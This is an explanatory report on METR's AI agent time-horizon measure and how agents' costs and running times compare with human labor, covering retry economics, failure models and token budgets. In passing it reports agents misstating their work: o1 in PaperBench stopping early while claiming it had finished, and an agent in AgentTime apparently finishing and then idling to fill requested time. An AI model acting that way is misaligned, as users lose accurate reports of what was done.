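# The cost and speed of AI agents at their time horizon, compared with human labor

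## What a time horizon measures, and the money and time it leaves out

An AI agent is a language model with a scaffold, software that gives the model tools and runs it step by step. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that it completes with a stated reliability, usually 50% or 80%. An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, introduced the measure in March 2025. METR's chart of time horizons against model release dates is now among the best-known charts of AI progress.

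METR's time horizon is a raw horizon, meaning that it leaves out the agent's own spending and running time, except as a ceiling on each attempt. A two-hour horizon could describe an agent that spends fifty cents in five minutes or one that spends a thousand dollars over a weekend. The difference may not matter much to someone who wants to know whether an AI could carry out a dangerous project at all. It matters more for forecasts of employment or of takeoff (the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it, and how fast that happens), because an agent that matches a researcher at ten times the salary will not replace many researchers. Analysts dispute whether agents are getting more expensive relative to people as horizons lengthen. One alternative measure, the expenditure horizon, is the budget above which a person is better value than an agent.

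### How METR builds the measure

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) starts from 170 tasks, nearly all in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. One nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. One eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster by writing custom code for graphics processors.

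METR then paid skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they could. The original study drew on more than 800 attempts and 2,529 hours of work. The human duration of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which one very slow attempt affects less than it would an ordinary average. The researchers estimated the durations of 21 tasks for which they had no human times.

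Agents attempt the same tasks, about eight times each in the original study and six times each in METR's current procedure, and every attempt counts as a success or a failure. Where a task has a graded score, the researchers set a threshold that represents human performance. They then fit one curve per agent:

p = σ(β · (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the predicted chance of success and t is the human task duration. The fit gives h and β for each agent. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. The equation is easier to use in terms of odds: p / (1 − p) = (h / t)^β.

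GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) on the forum LessWrong. An 80% chance means odds of four to one, so (137 / 25)^β = 4, which gives a β of about 0.81. With that slope, the curve predicts success on about 66% of one-hour tasks and 26% of eight-hour tasks. Because success declines gradually as tasks get longer, an agent with a two-hour horizon can complete some day-long tasks and fail some short ones. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were generally four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, though both doubled at almost the same rate.

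An agent with a 50% success rate may also succeed every time on some tasks and fail every time on others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A second attempt at a task that the agent always fails costs as much as the first and still doesn't complete the task.

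The hours on the time-horizon scale are less precise than they look. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems with a more flexible curve, and found that tasks hardly got harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. A jump in horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in the human times through to the results. The horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error as large as the spread between people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error would affect a comparison with wages, which depends on the level of the human hours rather than their trend.

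### Task length, running time and human attention

The most common misreading of a horizon is that it gives the time an agent can work on its own. METR rejects this reading outright, and so does *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of the economics of coding agents that uses METR's data. There are three separate durations here:

- human task duration, the time a skilled person typically takes to finish the task;
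- wall-clock time, which runs from the start of the agent's work to its end and includes any waiting;
- human attention time, the hours a person spends instructing, supervising and checking the agent.

METR gives only a rough estimate of wall-clock time. It reports that agents are typically "several times faster than humans on tasks they complete successfully", largely because they take fewer actions. They often write code in one go where a person would write and revise, and they need to look up less. METR does not publish exact times because they vary greatly with the agent's setup and with the inference provider, the company whose computers run the model. The estimate also covers only successful runs. A failed run still keeps the user waiting, whether it stops early or continues until it hits the limit.

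A long run also doesn't show that a task was hard. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that repeated failures can turn a job of twenty operations into one of eighty, so the length of a run often reflects error. The same paper cites Vending-Bench, a benchmark whose runs exceed 20 million tokens although its decisions are simple. (Tokens are the units of text that a model reads and writes, and providers charge by the token.) Some running time contains no work. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) tested whether agents could work for a requested length of time. In 14 of the 158 runs they reviewed by OpenAI's model Astra, the agent seemed to have finished and then slept.

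Human attention time can fall whether the agent's hours and spending rise or fall. In METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active human time to make a model-training script run faster with the help of one of two Anthropic models. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold saving in attention. The newer model could have cost more or less to run.

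Attention and wall-clock time also affect each other. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models a person who runs several agents at once and is only sometimes available to answer questions. While an agent waits for an answer, it can work on other parts of its task or search existing records, but it cannot finish until the question is settled. One busy supervisor can therefore delay several fast agents.

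### What goes on the bill

METR limits the tokens and time allowed for each attempt. After the runs, its staff check whether the model had enough tokens, which suggests that METR wants to measure the success an agent can achieve when money is not the constraint. METR's public description of the procedure includes no figure for either limit.

It follows that the total spent on an evaluation is not the price of the horizon it produces. Suppose an agent solves 49% of two-hour tasks within two million tokens and 50% within eight million. Its performance has levelled off, and its 50% horizon is two hours. Nearly all of that horizon was available for a quarter of the budget, and the remaining six million tokens went mostly into runs that failed anyway. Anyone who divided METR's total spending by the number of successes would get a price that no sensible buyer needs to pay. (The opposite mistake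 is possible too: if the limit cut off runs that were about to succeed, more money would buy a longer horizon.)

The cost of having an AI agent finish a task includes inference, the computing that the work itself needs, any failed attempts before one succeeds, and the time of the person who writes the instructions and checks the result. Inference costs roughly the number of tokens times the price per token. The work itself may need computing to train a small model, for instance, or to time a faster version of a program. A person doing the same job would need some of this computing too, so a comparison should include it on both sides.

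Some researchers use units other than dollars. *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?* (2026) defines the cost of a run as a weighted sum of waiting time, tokens, tool calls and files read. It also reports each quantity separately, so that its conclusions don't depend on one choice of weights. With dollars, the market has already set most of the weights, but the total leaves out delay unless someone puts a price on it.

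The cost ratio is the agent's cost for a task divided by the cost of human labor for the same task. For example, a job might take a person two hours at $120 an hour, while the agent fails once and then succeeds. The agent's prices in this example are invented.

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Tokens, two attempts at $15 | $30 |
| Computing for tests, two attempts at $5 | $10 |
| Ten minutes of a person's time for instructions and checking | $20 |
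| Agent's total | $60 |
| Two hours of a person's time | $240 |
| Cost ratio | 0.25 |

Cost parity means a ratio of one, which the agent would reach here at a total cost of $240. Counting only the tokens of the successful attempt would give a ratio of about 0.06, a quarter of the true value.

The human side of the fraction is just as debatable. METR times skilled people who are new to the project and don't know its code as an employee would. When Kwa and colleagues had both contractors and regular maintainers fix issues in METR's own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. If the two hours in the table are a contractor's, a maintainer at the same wage might need only 7 to 24 minutes, at a cost of $13 to $48. The agent's $60 is then 1.25 to 4.5 times the human cost. So the same agent can be much cheaper than hiring an outsider but more expensive than using an employee who already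 knows the code.

Only 286 of 558 human attempts at the longer tasks in the original study succeeded. METR bases its task durations on the successful attempts, but an employer also pays for the failed ones. ErnestScribbler estimates that counting failed human attempts would raise the measured horizons by 28% to 47%. The longer human times would also lower the agent's cost relative to a human's. This adjustment is in the opposite direction from the maintainer comparison, but much smaller.

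### Where horizons stand now

In January 2026 METR moved to a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1. METR (2026) re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, and the new figures mostly fell within the old margins of error. Models soon became too capable for the new set to measure reliably. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take this number literally in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The set had few very long tasks, and the human times for many of those were guesses. In May METR added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

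The current figures come from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published on November 20. It added a second batch of tasks that are more open-ended and would take people far longer, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, according to The Information, as cited in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). The original study put the doubling time at 207 days, or about seven months, for 2019 to early 2025. The horizon grows about tenfold in a year at the new pace, compared with about 3.4-fold at the old one.

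The work-week figure is less certain than the early ones because the human times for the new tasks are mostly estimates. If it is right, a task at the horizon costs $4,800 in human labor, for 40 hours at $120 an hour. If horizons grow tenfold in a year, that human cost also grows tenfold, and an agent's cost for a task at its horizon could grow just as fast without changing the ratio between the two.

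These figures hold mainly for work that a computer can check. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful, although the newest models came closer than those of a year before. Faisal also reports an analysis by the investor Ramez Naam of internal data that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published. Naam put the 80% horizon on employees' real tasks at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 41 and 33 times higher. One investor's adjusted figures are weak evidence for the exact size of the gap, but they fit METR's own finding that agents do worse on messier tasks. Checking also adds to the cost of some work. METR's standard tasks are scored automatically, so checking them costs almost nothing, but a skilled person has to read an evaluation design or a research plan to know whether the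 agent succeeded.

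## How the cost of a success depends on task length, failure and checking

An agent that fails half the time costs more than its price per attempt suggests, because someone has to pay for the failures and for finding out which attempts they were. Let a be the cost of an attempt, v the cost of checking it and p the chance that it succeeds. If every attempt has the same chance, whatever happened before, the agent needs 1/p attempts on average, and a success costs:

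(a + v) / p

*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula without the checking term. When a model can never solve a problem, p is zero and the cost is infinite, so the paper also includes a human expert as an option and uses the lower of the two costs.

The formula always gives the average cost per success for a company that tries a thousand different tasks once each. For a company that retries one particular task until it succeeds, the formula also relies on the badly mistaken assumption that failures are independent, so that the fifth attempt is as likely to work as the first.

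The cost of checking can change which agent is cheaper per success. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven agents on finding and repairing security flaws in 250 software repositories. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash succeeded on 57.6% of attempts at $0.04 each, and Claude Opus 5.5 on 67.1% at $1.85 each. That is $0.07 per success for DeepSeek and $2.76 for Claude. In the benchmark, a program checks the repairs. If a person had to check each attempt for $60, Claude would be cheaper, at $92 per success against $104 for DeepSeek.

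### The half-life model

The chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and the cost of long tasks depends on how fast it falls. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human task duration, as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. With t for that duration and h for the 50% horizon:

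p = 2^(−t / h)

The 50% horizon is then the agent's half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work, because doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. The agent is highly reliable only on much shorter tasks. Its 80% horizon is about a third of its 50% horizon, and its 99% horizon is about one-seventieth.

Ord suggests that agents fail more often on long tasks because these consist of many steps in a row, any of which can ruin the whole, and because agents are bad at recovering from mistakes. In METR's data, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. The model would then predict a 6% success rate at 12 hours, but the actual rate was above 20%. People may be better at repairing their errors, but Ord also notes that the human data mix people of different ability, which would produce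 the same pattern.

He gave up the constant failure rate in February 2026. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted METR's data with a more general curve:

p = 2^(−(t / h)^k)

This is the half-life model when k is 1. When k is below 1, the chance of failing in the next minute falls as the task goes on. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every AI model and clustered around 0.6, compared with about 0.37 for people. Agents therefore do better than the half-life model predicts on tasks beyond their horizon, and worse on shorter ones. GPT-5, for example, has a 50% horizon of 137 minutes. Its 80% horizon would be 44 minutes under the half-life model and between 21 and 27 minutes with a k of 0.6 to 0.7. METR's curve gives 25 minutes.

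### What longer tasks cost

Margot Stakenborg added prices to the half-life model in early February 2026. Human cost grows in proportion to task length, and the cost of one agent attempt grows roughly in proportion too. But the number of attempts needed doubles with every additional half-life, so the agent's cost per success grows exponentially. Beyond some task length, a person is therefore cheaper, however cheap the agent is.

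In her base case, the agent has a half-life of five hours and takes 80 steps per hour of human work, at $0.22 a step, and a person costs $150 an hour. She also allows for some human oversight and for steps that cost more in long runs. An eight-hour task then costs half as much with the agent as with a person, and a 16-hour task costs 1.37 times as much. An 80-hour task would take the agent 65,536 attempts at about $1,900 each, or $124 million in total, compared with $12,000 for a person.

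Stakenborg concluded that cheaper inference can't do much about this, and the arithmetic mostly supports her. If we ignore oversight and the rising cost of steps, an attempt costs about 12% as much as the human labor. The agent can therefore make about 8.5 attempts per success before it costs more than the human, which puts the break-even point at 3.1 half-lives, or about 15 hours. Halving the price of inference adds one half-life (five hours) to the break-even point, while doubling the half-life doubles it to 31 hours.

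After Ord pointed her to Hamilton's analysis, she published a revision with a k of 0.7, which makes success on long tasks much more likely. The table below gives the cost ratio under the half-life model and under her revision, before any checking. The last column applies METR's own curve to the same prices, using the slope of 0.81 that fits GPT-5. On that curve, the expected number of attempts is 1 + (t / h)^0.81, so it doesn't grow exponentially with task length.

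| Human task duration | Half-life model | Revision, k = 0.7 | METR's curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| 40 hours | 30 | 2.3 | 0.75 |
| 80 hours | 7,700 | 15 | 1.2 |

All three curves have the same five-hour horizon and nearly agree at eight hours, but at 80 hours they differ by a factor of several thousand. The half-life column is the least credible because Ord has abandoned that model. Ord reports that METR's curve fits slightly better than Hamilton's but finds Hamilton's more plausible a priori, and there is too little data at the extremes to decide between them. We can therefore safely say that an agent gets worse value as tasks go far beyond its horizon, but not that the cost of a success rises extremely steeply.

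The best agents' horizon has also grown since February, to about a work week. An agent with a 40-hour horizon needs two attempts on average to complete a 40-hour task under any of these curves. The large differences between the curves appear at tasks of about four months.

The cost of checking is harder to reduce. Stakenborg's revision also considers a person who spends 20% of the task's human duration checking each attempt. At a five-hour horizon, this raises the ratio for a 40-hour task from 2.3 to 6.2, and the checking costs more than the computing. Whichever curve is right, if checking an attempt costs a fifth as much as doing the task by hand, even an agent that costs nothing to run saves money only if it succeeds more than a fifth of the time.

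### Whether to try again

All these calculations divide by an average success rate, which treats each failure as chance. But METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its time horizon and always failed on another third, so its results varied between attempts only on the remaining third.

In an example with invented prices, a four-hour task costs $480 when a person does it. An attempt by the agent costs $15, having a person check it costs $60, and the average success rate is 50%. If the company allows one attempt and gives the job to a person when it fails, the expected cost is $75 plus half of $480, or $315, regardless of the pattern of failures.

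Suppose the agent gets a second attempt before a person takes over. If failures are independent, the first attempt costs $75, half of tasks need a second attempt at another $75, and the quarter where both attempts fail need a person at $480. The expected cost is $232.50 per task. Under the thirds pattern, with a 50% chance of success in the varying third, both attempts fail on all of the hopeless third and a quarter of the varying third, or five tasks in twelve. The expected cost is then $312.50.

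| Policy | Independent failures | Thirds pattern |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, then a person | $315.00 | $315.00 |
| Two attempts, then a person | $232.50 | $312.50 |
| Saved by allowing the second attempt | $82.50 | $2.50 |

The saving almost disappears because two-thirds of the tasks that fail once are ones the agent can't do, so a second attempt has a one-in-six chance of working instead of one in two. A one-in-six chance of avoiding $480 of labor is worth $80, and the attempt with its check costs $75. After two failures the chance drops to one in ten, which is worth only $48, so a third attempt would lose money.

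If a test suite checks the work for free, another attempt costs only $15 and is worth making whenever its chance of success is above about 3%. Under the thirds pattern, it is then worth trying up to four times, and the expected cost falls to about $204. Of that, $160 pays people to do the third of the tasks that the agent never manages.

The division into thirds is probably a little too simple, because METR runs each task about six times, and an agent that succeeds at a task one time in ten would fail all six runs more often than not. At these prices, such a task is worth retrying if a test suite checks the results, but not if a person does.

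Larger experiments show the same pattern. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran agents ten times on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a test made from real software issues. The model Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of tasks on a single attempt. It solved 76.2% at least once in five attempts, and 49.1% all five times. If failures were independent, those last two figures would have been over 99% and about 10%. They also found that two runs of the same agent on the same task usually diverge within the first few percent of the text, so the agent often takes a different route and still fails.

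OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, one of the newest models, also tended to fail repeatedly on the same tasks. In the security benchmark, it succeeded on 64.2% of attempts. If the attempts had been independent, four per task would have solved about 98% of tasks, but they solved only 72.8%. The model passed all four attempts on 138 of the 250 tasks, passed some on 44, and failed all four on 68. Some of the repeated failures may be refusals, because Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues count an attempt as failed when a safety filter blocks it.

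*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) gives the general mathematics for models answering single questions. If a problem has a fixed chance of success, the chance that every attempt fails falls exponentially as attempts are added. The average of this failure rate over many problems can fall much more slowly, as a power law, if enough of them have a very small chance of success. This is because the early attempts solve the easy problems, so those that remain are mostly hard.

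The more optimistic columns of the cost table may understate the cost of hard tasks. Ord suggested to Stakenborg that a declining failure rate makes running an agent many times somewhat more practical. But Ord had noted in a footnote to his original paper that the decline could come from mixing tasks. If some tasks are easier per minute than others, the average success rate falls slowly at long durations even if the failure rate is constant within every task. The agent's successes on very long tasks are then concentrated in the easy ones. Stakenborg's revision implies 19.5 attempts per success on a 40-hour task, which could be right on average across a large batch but useless for estimating the cost of a hard task.

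A buyer who does want to retry may do better to switch agents. Claude Opus 5.5, with up to four attempts at each task, solved 33 of the 68 security tasks that GPT-6 Astra failed four times. The three leading agents each solved between 193 and 198 tasks at least once, and together they solved 226. Models differ in which tasks they fail, so one agent's failure is weaker evidence that another agent will fail than that the same agent will fail again.

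Retrying therefore suits tasks whose outcome varies from run to run and whose results are cheap to check compared with the labor they replace. Fixing a bug covered by good tests is a natural candidate, but a market analysis is a poor one if an expert needs an hour to read each attempt, even if the agent writes it for a dollar.

### Automating part of a task

A company can also give the agent only part of the work. Suppose three hours of the four-hour task are programming that a test suite can check, and the last hour requires expert judgment. The agent does the programming for $12 and succeeds 85% of the time, and a person redoes it for $360 when the agent fails. The person always does the last hour, for $120. Because the agent doesn't do the hour of work that is hardest to check, the expected cost is $186, compared with $312.50 for giving it the whole task and checking the result by hand.

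Splitting a task adds costs because someone has to hand over and check the work at each boundary. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, show that these costs can make automating a step cheaper even when a person does that step better. In their model, human time is the only cost, a person checks only the last of several consecutive AI steps, and the AI repeats the whole chain until the result is right.

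In one example, three steps take 25, 6 and 8 units of time by hand, and the AI's chances of success on them are 95%, 30% and 90%. If each step is considered separately, the first two take less time by hand and only the third is worth giving to the AI, for a total of 35.4 units. But a check at the end of the third step takes only 4 units, and the AI gets all three steps right about a quarter of the time. Repeating the whole chain until the result passes therefore takes 15.6 units on average, less than half as much.

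This result also depends on failures being independent. If a step that fails once will always fail, and a person takes over after one attempt, the chain costs about 33 and using AI only for the third step costs about 36. Most of the advantage is gone, but some remains because one check costs so much less than 39 units of manual work. Long chains make sense when the AI is reliable at most of the steps, or when a retry has a fresh chance of working.

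The order of a job's steps also affects whether AI is worth using. Demirer and colleagues describe a job with two steps that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. If the good steps are next to each other, one check covers both and AI is worth using. If they alternate with the bad ones, the cheapest arrangement uses no AI. A comparison of documented business processes supports this. Among jobs with the same share of steps suited to AI, AI is used for fewer of those steps when they are scattered.

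Partial automation may also be cheaper because the last gains in accuracy are the most expensive. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, model a firm that pays for data, training and a larger model to improve accuracy. Each improvement costs more than the one before, so the firm often stops before full automation and leaves the remaining cases to people. Across 420 visual tasks in 263 occupations, they found that work accounting for about 11% of the pay was worth automating at the level of a single firm, mostly through partial automation.

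That percentage is a poor guide to agents because it covers computer vision and assumes that each firm pays the fixed cost of adapting its own system. Li and colleagues find that the percentage rises sharply when many firms use the same system, which is how most companies buy agents. Firms that adopt a shared system also tend to automate most of the task, leaving only a small part to people.

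## What happens to the horizon when an agent may spend more

A company can let an agent spend more on each attempt instead of paying for more attempts. An agent's budget is the most it may spend on one attempt, in tokens, dollars or hours. How much a larger budget lengthens the time horizon depends on the model, the kind of work and how the scaffold uses the budget.

Early experiments suggested that agents gained little from extra time. On RE-Bench, a 2024 set of seven open-ended machine-learning engineering tasks, agents scored higher than people at first, but people overtook them when both had longer to work. Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in *PaperBench*, where agents reproduce the results of machine-learning papers from scratch and are scored on the weighted share of each paper's requirements they meet.

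Across 20 papers, OpenAI's model o1 scored 13.2% with a 12-hour limit. It often stopped early, claiming it had finished or had hit a problem it couldn't solve. When the researchers removed its option to stop and prompted it to work piece by piece, it scored 24.4%. Raising the limit to 36 hours then added only 1.6 points.

Three people attempted each of the four papers in the human comparison, and only the best attempt at each paper counted. o1 led in the early hours, but its score hardly rose after the first hour, and people were ahead after 24 hours. On the three papers that people worked on for 48 hours, they scored 41.4% and o1 scored 26.6%.

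A 12-hour run cost about $400 in model fees. At that rate, 24 hours would cost about $800, while a person paid $120 an hour would cost $2,880 for the same time. Continuing the same run would have helped little, but the difference could have paid for more attempts. More attempts did help on RE-Bench, according to *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* (2026), a post on the blog of METR's Joel Becker. A single attempt levelled off with time, but the best score kept rising with the number of attempts, although METR's staff had expected it to flatten. Most RE-Bench tasks let the agent see its score as it works, so a scaffold can run several attempts and keep the best. The single run therefore levelled off before reaching the limit of what the model could do.

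### METR's charts of horizon against budget

With its evaluation of GPT-5 in August 2025, METR published a chart of time horizon against cost per task. METR ran each agent once, with a constant token budget, and then recounted the results at lower costs, treating any run that was unfinished at that cost as a failure. At a threshold of $1, for example, a run that solved its task for $3 counts as a failure.

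The dollar figures for OpenAI's models are rough, because METR approximated the costs of o3 and GPT-5 from those of o1, a particularly expensive model. Ord suspects in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025) that this made o3 and GPT-5 look several times too expensive. Such an error would move a curve sideways on the chart's logarithmic scale without changing its shape.

The human line on the chart is nearly straight, since an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much in wages as a one-hour task. The agents' curves rise steeply and then flatten. By Ord's figures, GPT-5 reached a horizon of 45 minutes at about $10 a task and two hours at about $240, or 24 times the money for 2.7 times the horizon. (He took the chart as evidence that agents' hourly costs are rising, which other analysts dispute.)

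Some of the curves also jump at the right-hand end, where the budget runs out. METR later explained that agents get a reminder to submit their work when they are close to the token limit, and some submit only then. Ord infers that these agents were still making progress while their curves looked flat, in which case a larger budget might have raised their horizons further. But an agent may instead have finished long before the reminder and not submitted. The chart would then show its success at far too high a cost, and a larger budget would not have raised its horizon.

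The low-budget end of such a chart has a different weakness. METR (2026), in a review of ways to measure agents' ability, points out that stopping a long run early is equivalent to a separate run with a smaller budget only if the agent ignores how much it has left. In some of METR's later runs, the agent received messages showing how many tokens remained, so an agent with a large budget had a reason to work slowly. Its results after the first dollar probably understate what it could do with only a dollar.

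In November 2025 METR drew a second chart for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, using tokens instead of dollars. Counting tokens avoids guessing at prices, but METR warns against comparing token counts between models. Codex-Max, for example, used more tokens per action because OpenAI's interface could not return several candidate actions from one request. METR therefore allowed it 32 million tokens per attempt, the largest budget METR had used in any evaluation. Gains beyond 5 million tokens were modest, and METR concluded that the models on the chart were unlikely to benefit from larger budgets.

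A better scaffold might use the money more effectively. METR (2026) tested this with two commercial scaffolds, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. METR's own scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe, are more general. ReAct has the model take one action at a time and look at the result. Triframe has the model generate several possible actions at each step, has other copies of the model rate them, and carries out only the best. Claude Opus 4.5 had a budget of 8 million tokens and GPT-5 had 16 million.

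Neither commercial scaffold made a statistically significant difference to the time horizon. When METR resampled the data, Opus 4.5 had a longer horizon with Claude Code than with ReAct in 50.7% of samples, and GPT-5 had a longer one with Codex than with Triframe in 14.5%. Because the Claude Code curve hadn't clearly flattened, METR repeated that measurement with 32 million tokens, and the horizon barely changed. The commercial scaffolds may have been at a disadvantage because companies design them for users who check in on the work. GPT-5 with Codex, for example, ended many runs by offering further help, though no user was present.

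### Where larger budgets help

*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026), a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) with the security company Irregular, found much larger gains in cybersecurity. It raised the limit to 50 million tokens per attempt, and about 8% of AISI's tasks were solvable only with between 10 and 50 million tokens. Models released since November 2025 gained more from the extra tokens than older ones. The average run cost about $10 and the most expensive less than $60.

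Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so each extra success costs more than the last. Suppose an agent solves 20% of tasks within 5 million tokens and another 5% with every doubling, and tokens cost $1.20 per million. If failed runs use their whole budget, the average cost per success is at most about $66 with a limit of 20 million tokens and $105 with 40 million. But the extra successes gained by raising the limit from 20 to 40 million cost up to $336 each. That is less than the $1,200 a person would cost for a ten-hour task, but more than the $240 for a two-hour task.

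Very small budgets can be poor value too, because almost no runs succeed. AISI found that the cost per success on difficult tasks first fell and then rose as the budget increased. Above the budget where that cost is lowest, more of the money goes to runs that have already made a fatal mistake or reached a problem the model can't solve.

A later study, AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026), translated these gains into 80% time horizons. With the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the horizon on security tasks from roughly two hours to 14 hours. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to four hours. Over the past year, the horizon also grew about 60% faster at the larger budget. AISI had previously estimated that the horizon doubled every 4.7 months at the smaller budget, and 60% faster growth would mean doubling every 2.9 months.

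The 14-hour figure is rough because the tasks are too easy for the newest models. AISI keeps the 2.5-million limit in its regular measurements partly because, without it, models succeed too often for a horizon to be calculated. The larger budget still costs far less than human labor. A 14-hour task costs $1,680 in labor at $120 an hour, and $60, the most that any run cost in the earlier study, is under 4% of that. The newest models may cost more per token, but spending could rise a lot before an attempt cost as much as a person.

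Other kinds of work respond very differently. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, ran six models on five benchmarks outside security, using the same scaffold throughout. The table shows the average gain from raising the budget above the largest one in common use. The last column gives the gain per tenfold increase in tokens, because the budget increases varied so much in size.

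| Benchmark | Tokens, usual budget | Tokens, larger budget | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
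| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

McFadyen and colleagues say that agents have little left to gain on either software benchmark from spending beyond the usual budgets. This is convincing for SWE-Bench Pro, but less so for TerminalBench, where the budget rose by only about a third and scores were still climbing almost as fast as in mathematics. However, a rate based on such a small increase is uncertain. The FrontierMath result is also weak, because it rests on only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models.

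The gains also depend on whether the agent learns that an answer was wrong. The researchers let the models submit up to 999 answers per attempt and counted the attempt as a success if any answer was right. In half of the runs, they told the model whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. Some of the extra money therefore paid for more guesses, which are worth much less to a company that can't tell which guess is right.

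Many runs failed for reasons other than the budget. On SWE-Bench Pro, FrontierMath and HealthBench, over 90% of unsolved runs without feedback ended because the model kept repeating nearly the same answer. On TerminalBench, about a third of such runs used up their tokens, which fits the steeper curve.

METR's flat curves and AISI's rising ones are compatible. METR tested a larger budget mainly on software tasks and started from 8 million tokens, while AISI's horizon comparison started from 2.5 million. AISI also found that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised scores on the two software benchmarks by about 25%, so software agents do benefit from a larger budget, up to a point. The model METR retested, Opus 4.5, is older than the models that gained most in AISI's tests. Becker wrote after that retest that METR doesn't yet know where the limits are. The Decoder reports that in a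 July 2026 test, METR let six models spend up to $10,000 per run on speeding up a training program, and estimated that people became better value than the models at somewhere between $0 and $3,300.

### Why newer models gain more

Newer models gain more from a large budget mostly because they can solve harder tasks, and do so more consistently, than older models can at any budget tested. McFadyen and colleagues separated these improvements from efficiency, the number of tokens a model needs for a task it can solve. Newer models succeeded on more tasks in all six benchmarks they analyzed, including one of security tasks, but used significantly fewer tokens in only four. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off early as the budget grew, while later ones generally kept improving. A small fixed budget therefore understates the newest models' abilities most and makes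 progress look slower than it is.

Longer tasks also need more tokens. For each of 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own security tasks, AISI took the successful run that used the fewest tokens. The tokens needed rose as a power of the time the task takes a person, with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1. With an exponent of 1, a task that takes a person ten times as long needs ten times the tokens.

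AISI also gives rough examples: thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for a one-hour task and billions for a one-week task. These rise faster than the exponent implies, since the one-hour task uses about 1,000 times as many tokens as the one-minute task but is only 60 times as long. The exponent is the better guide because it was fitted to data, but individual tasks vary a lot around the fitted trend.

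A fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first. None of the models AISI tested completed The Last Ones, a simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens. With a limit of 10 million, all of them would have failed, regardless of capability.

### Longer runs, parallel attempts and many agents

Two agents with the same budget in dollars can take very different amounts of time, depending on how they spend it.

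| How the agent spends more | Money | Wall-clock time |
|---|---|---|
| Longer reasoning before each action | More | More |
| More steps in one run | More | More |
| Parallel attempts at the whole task | More | About the same |
| Several agents dividing the task | Usually more | Less, if the task can be divided |

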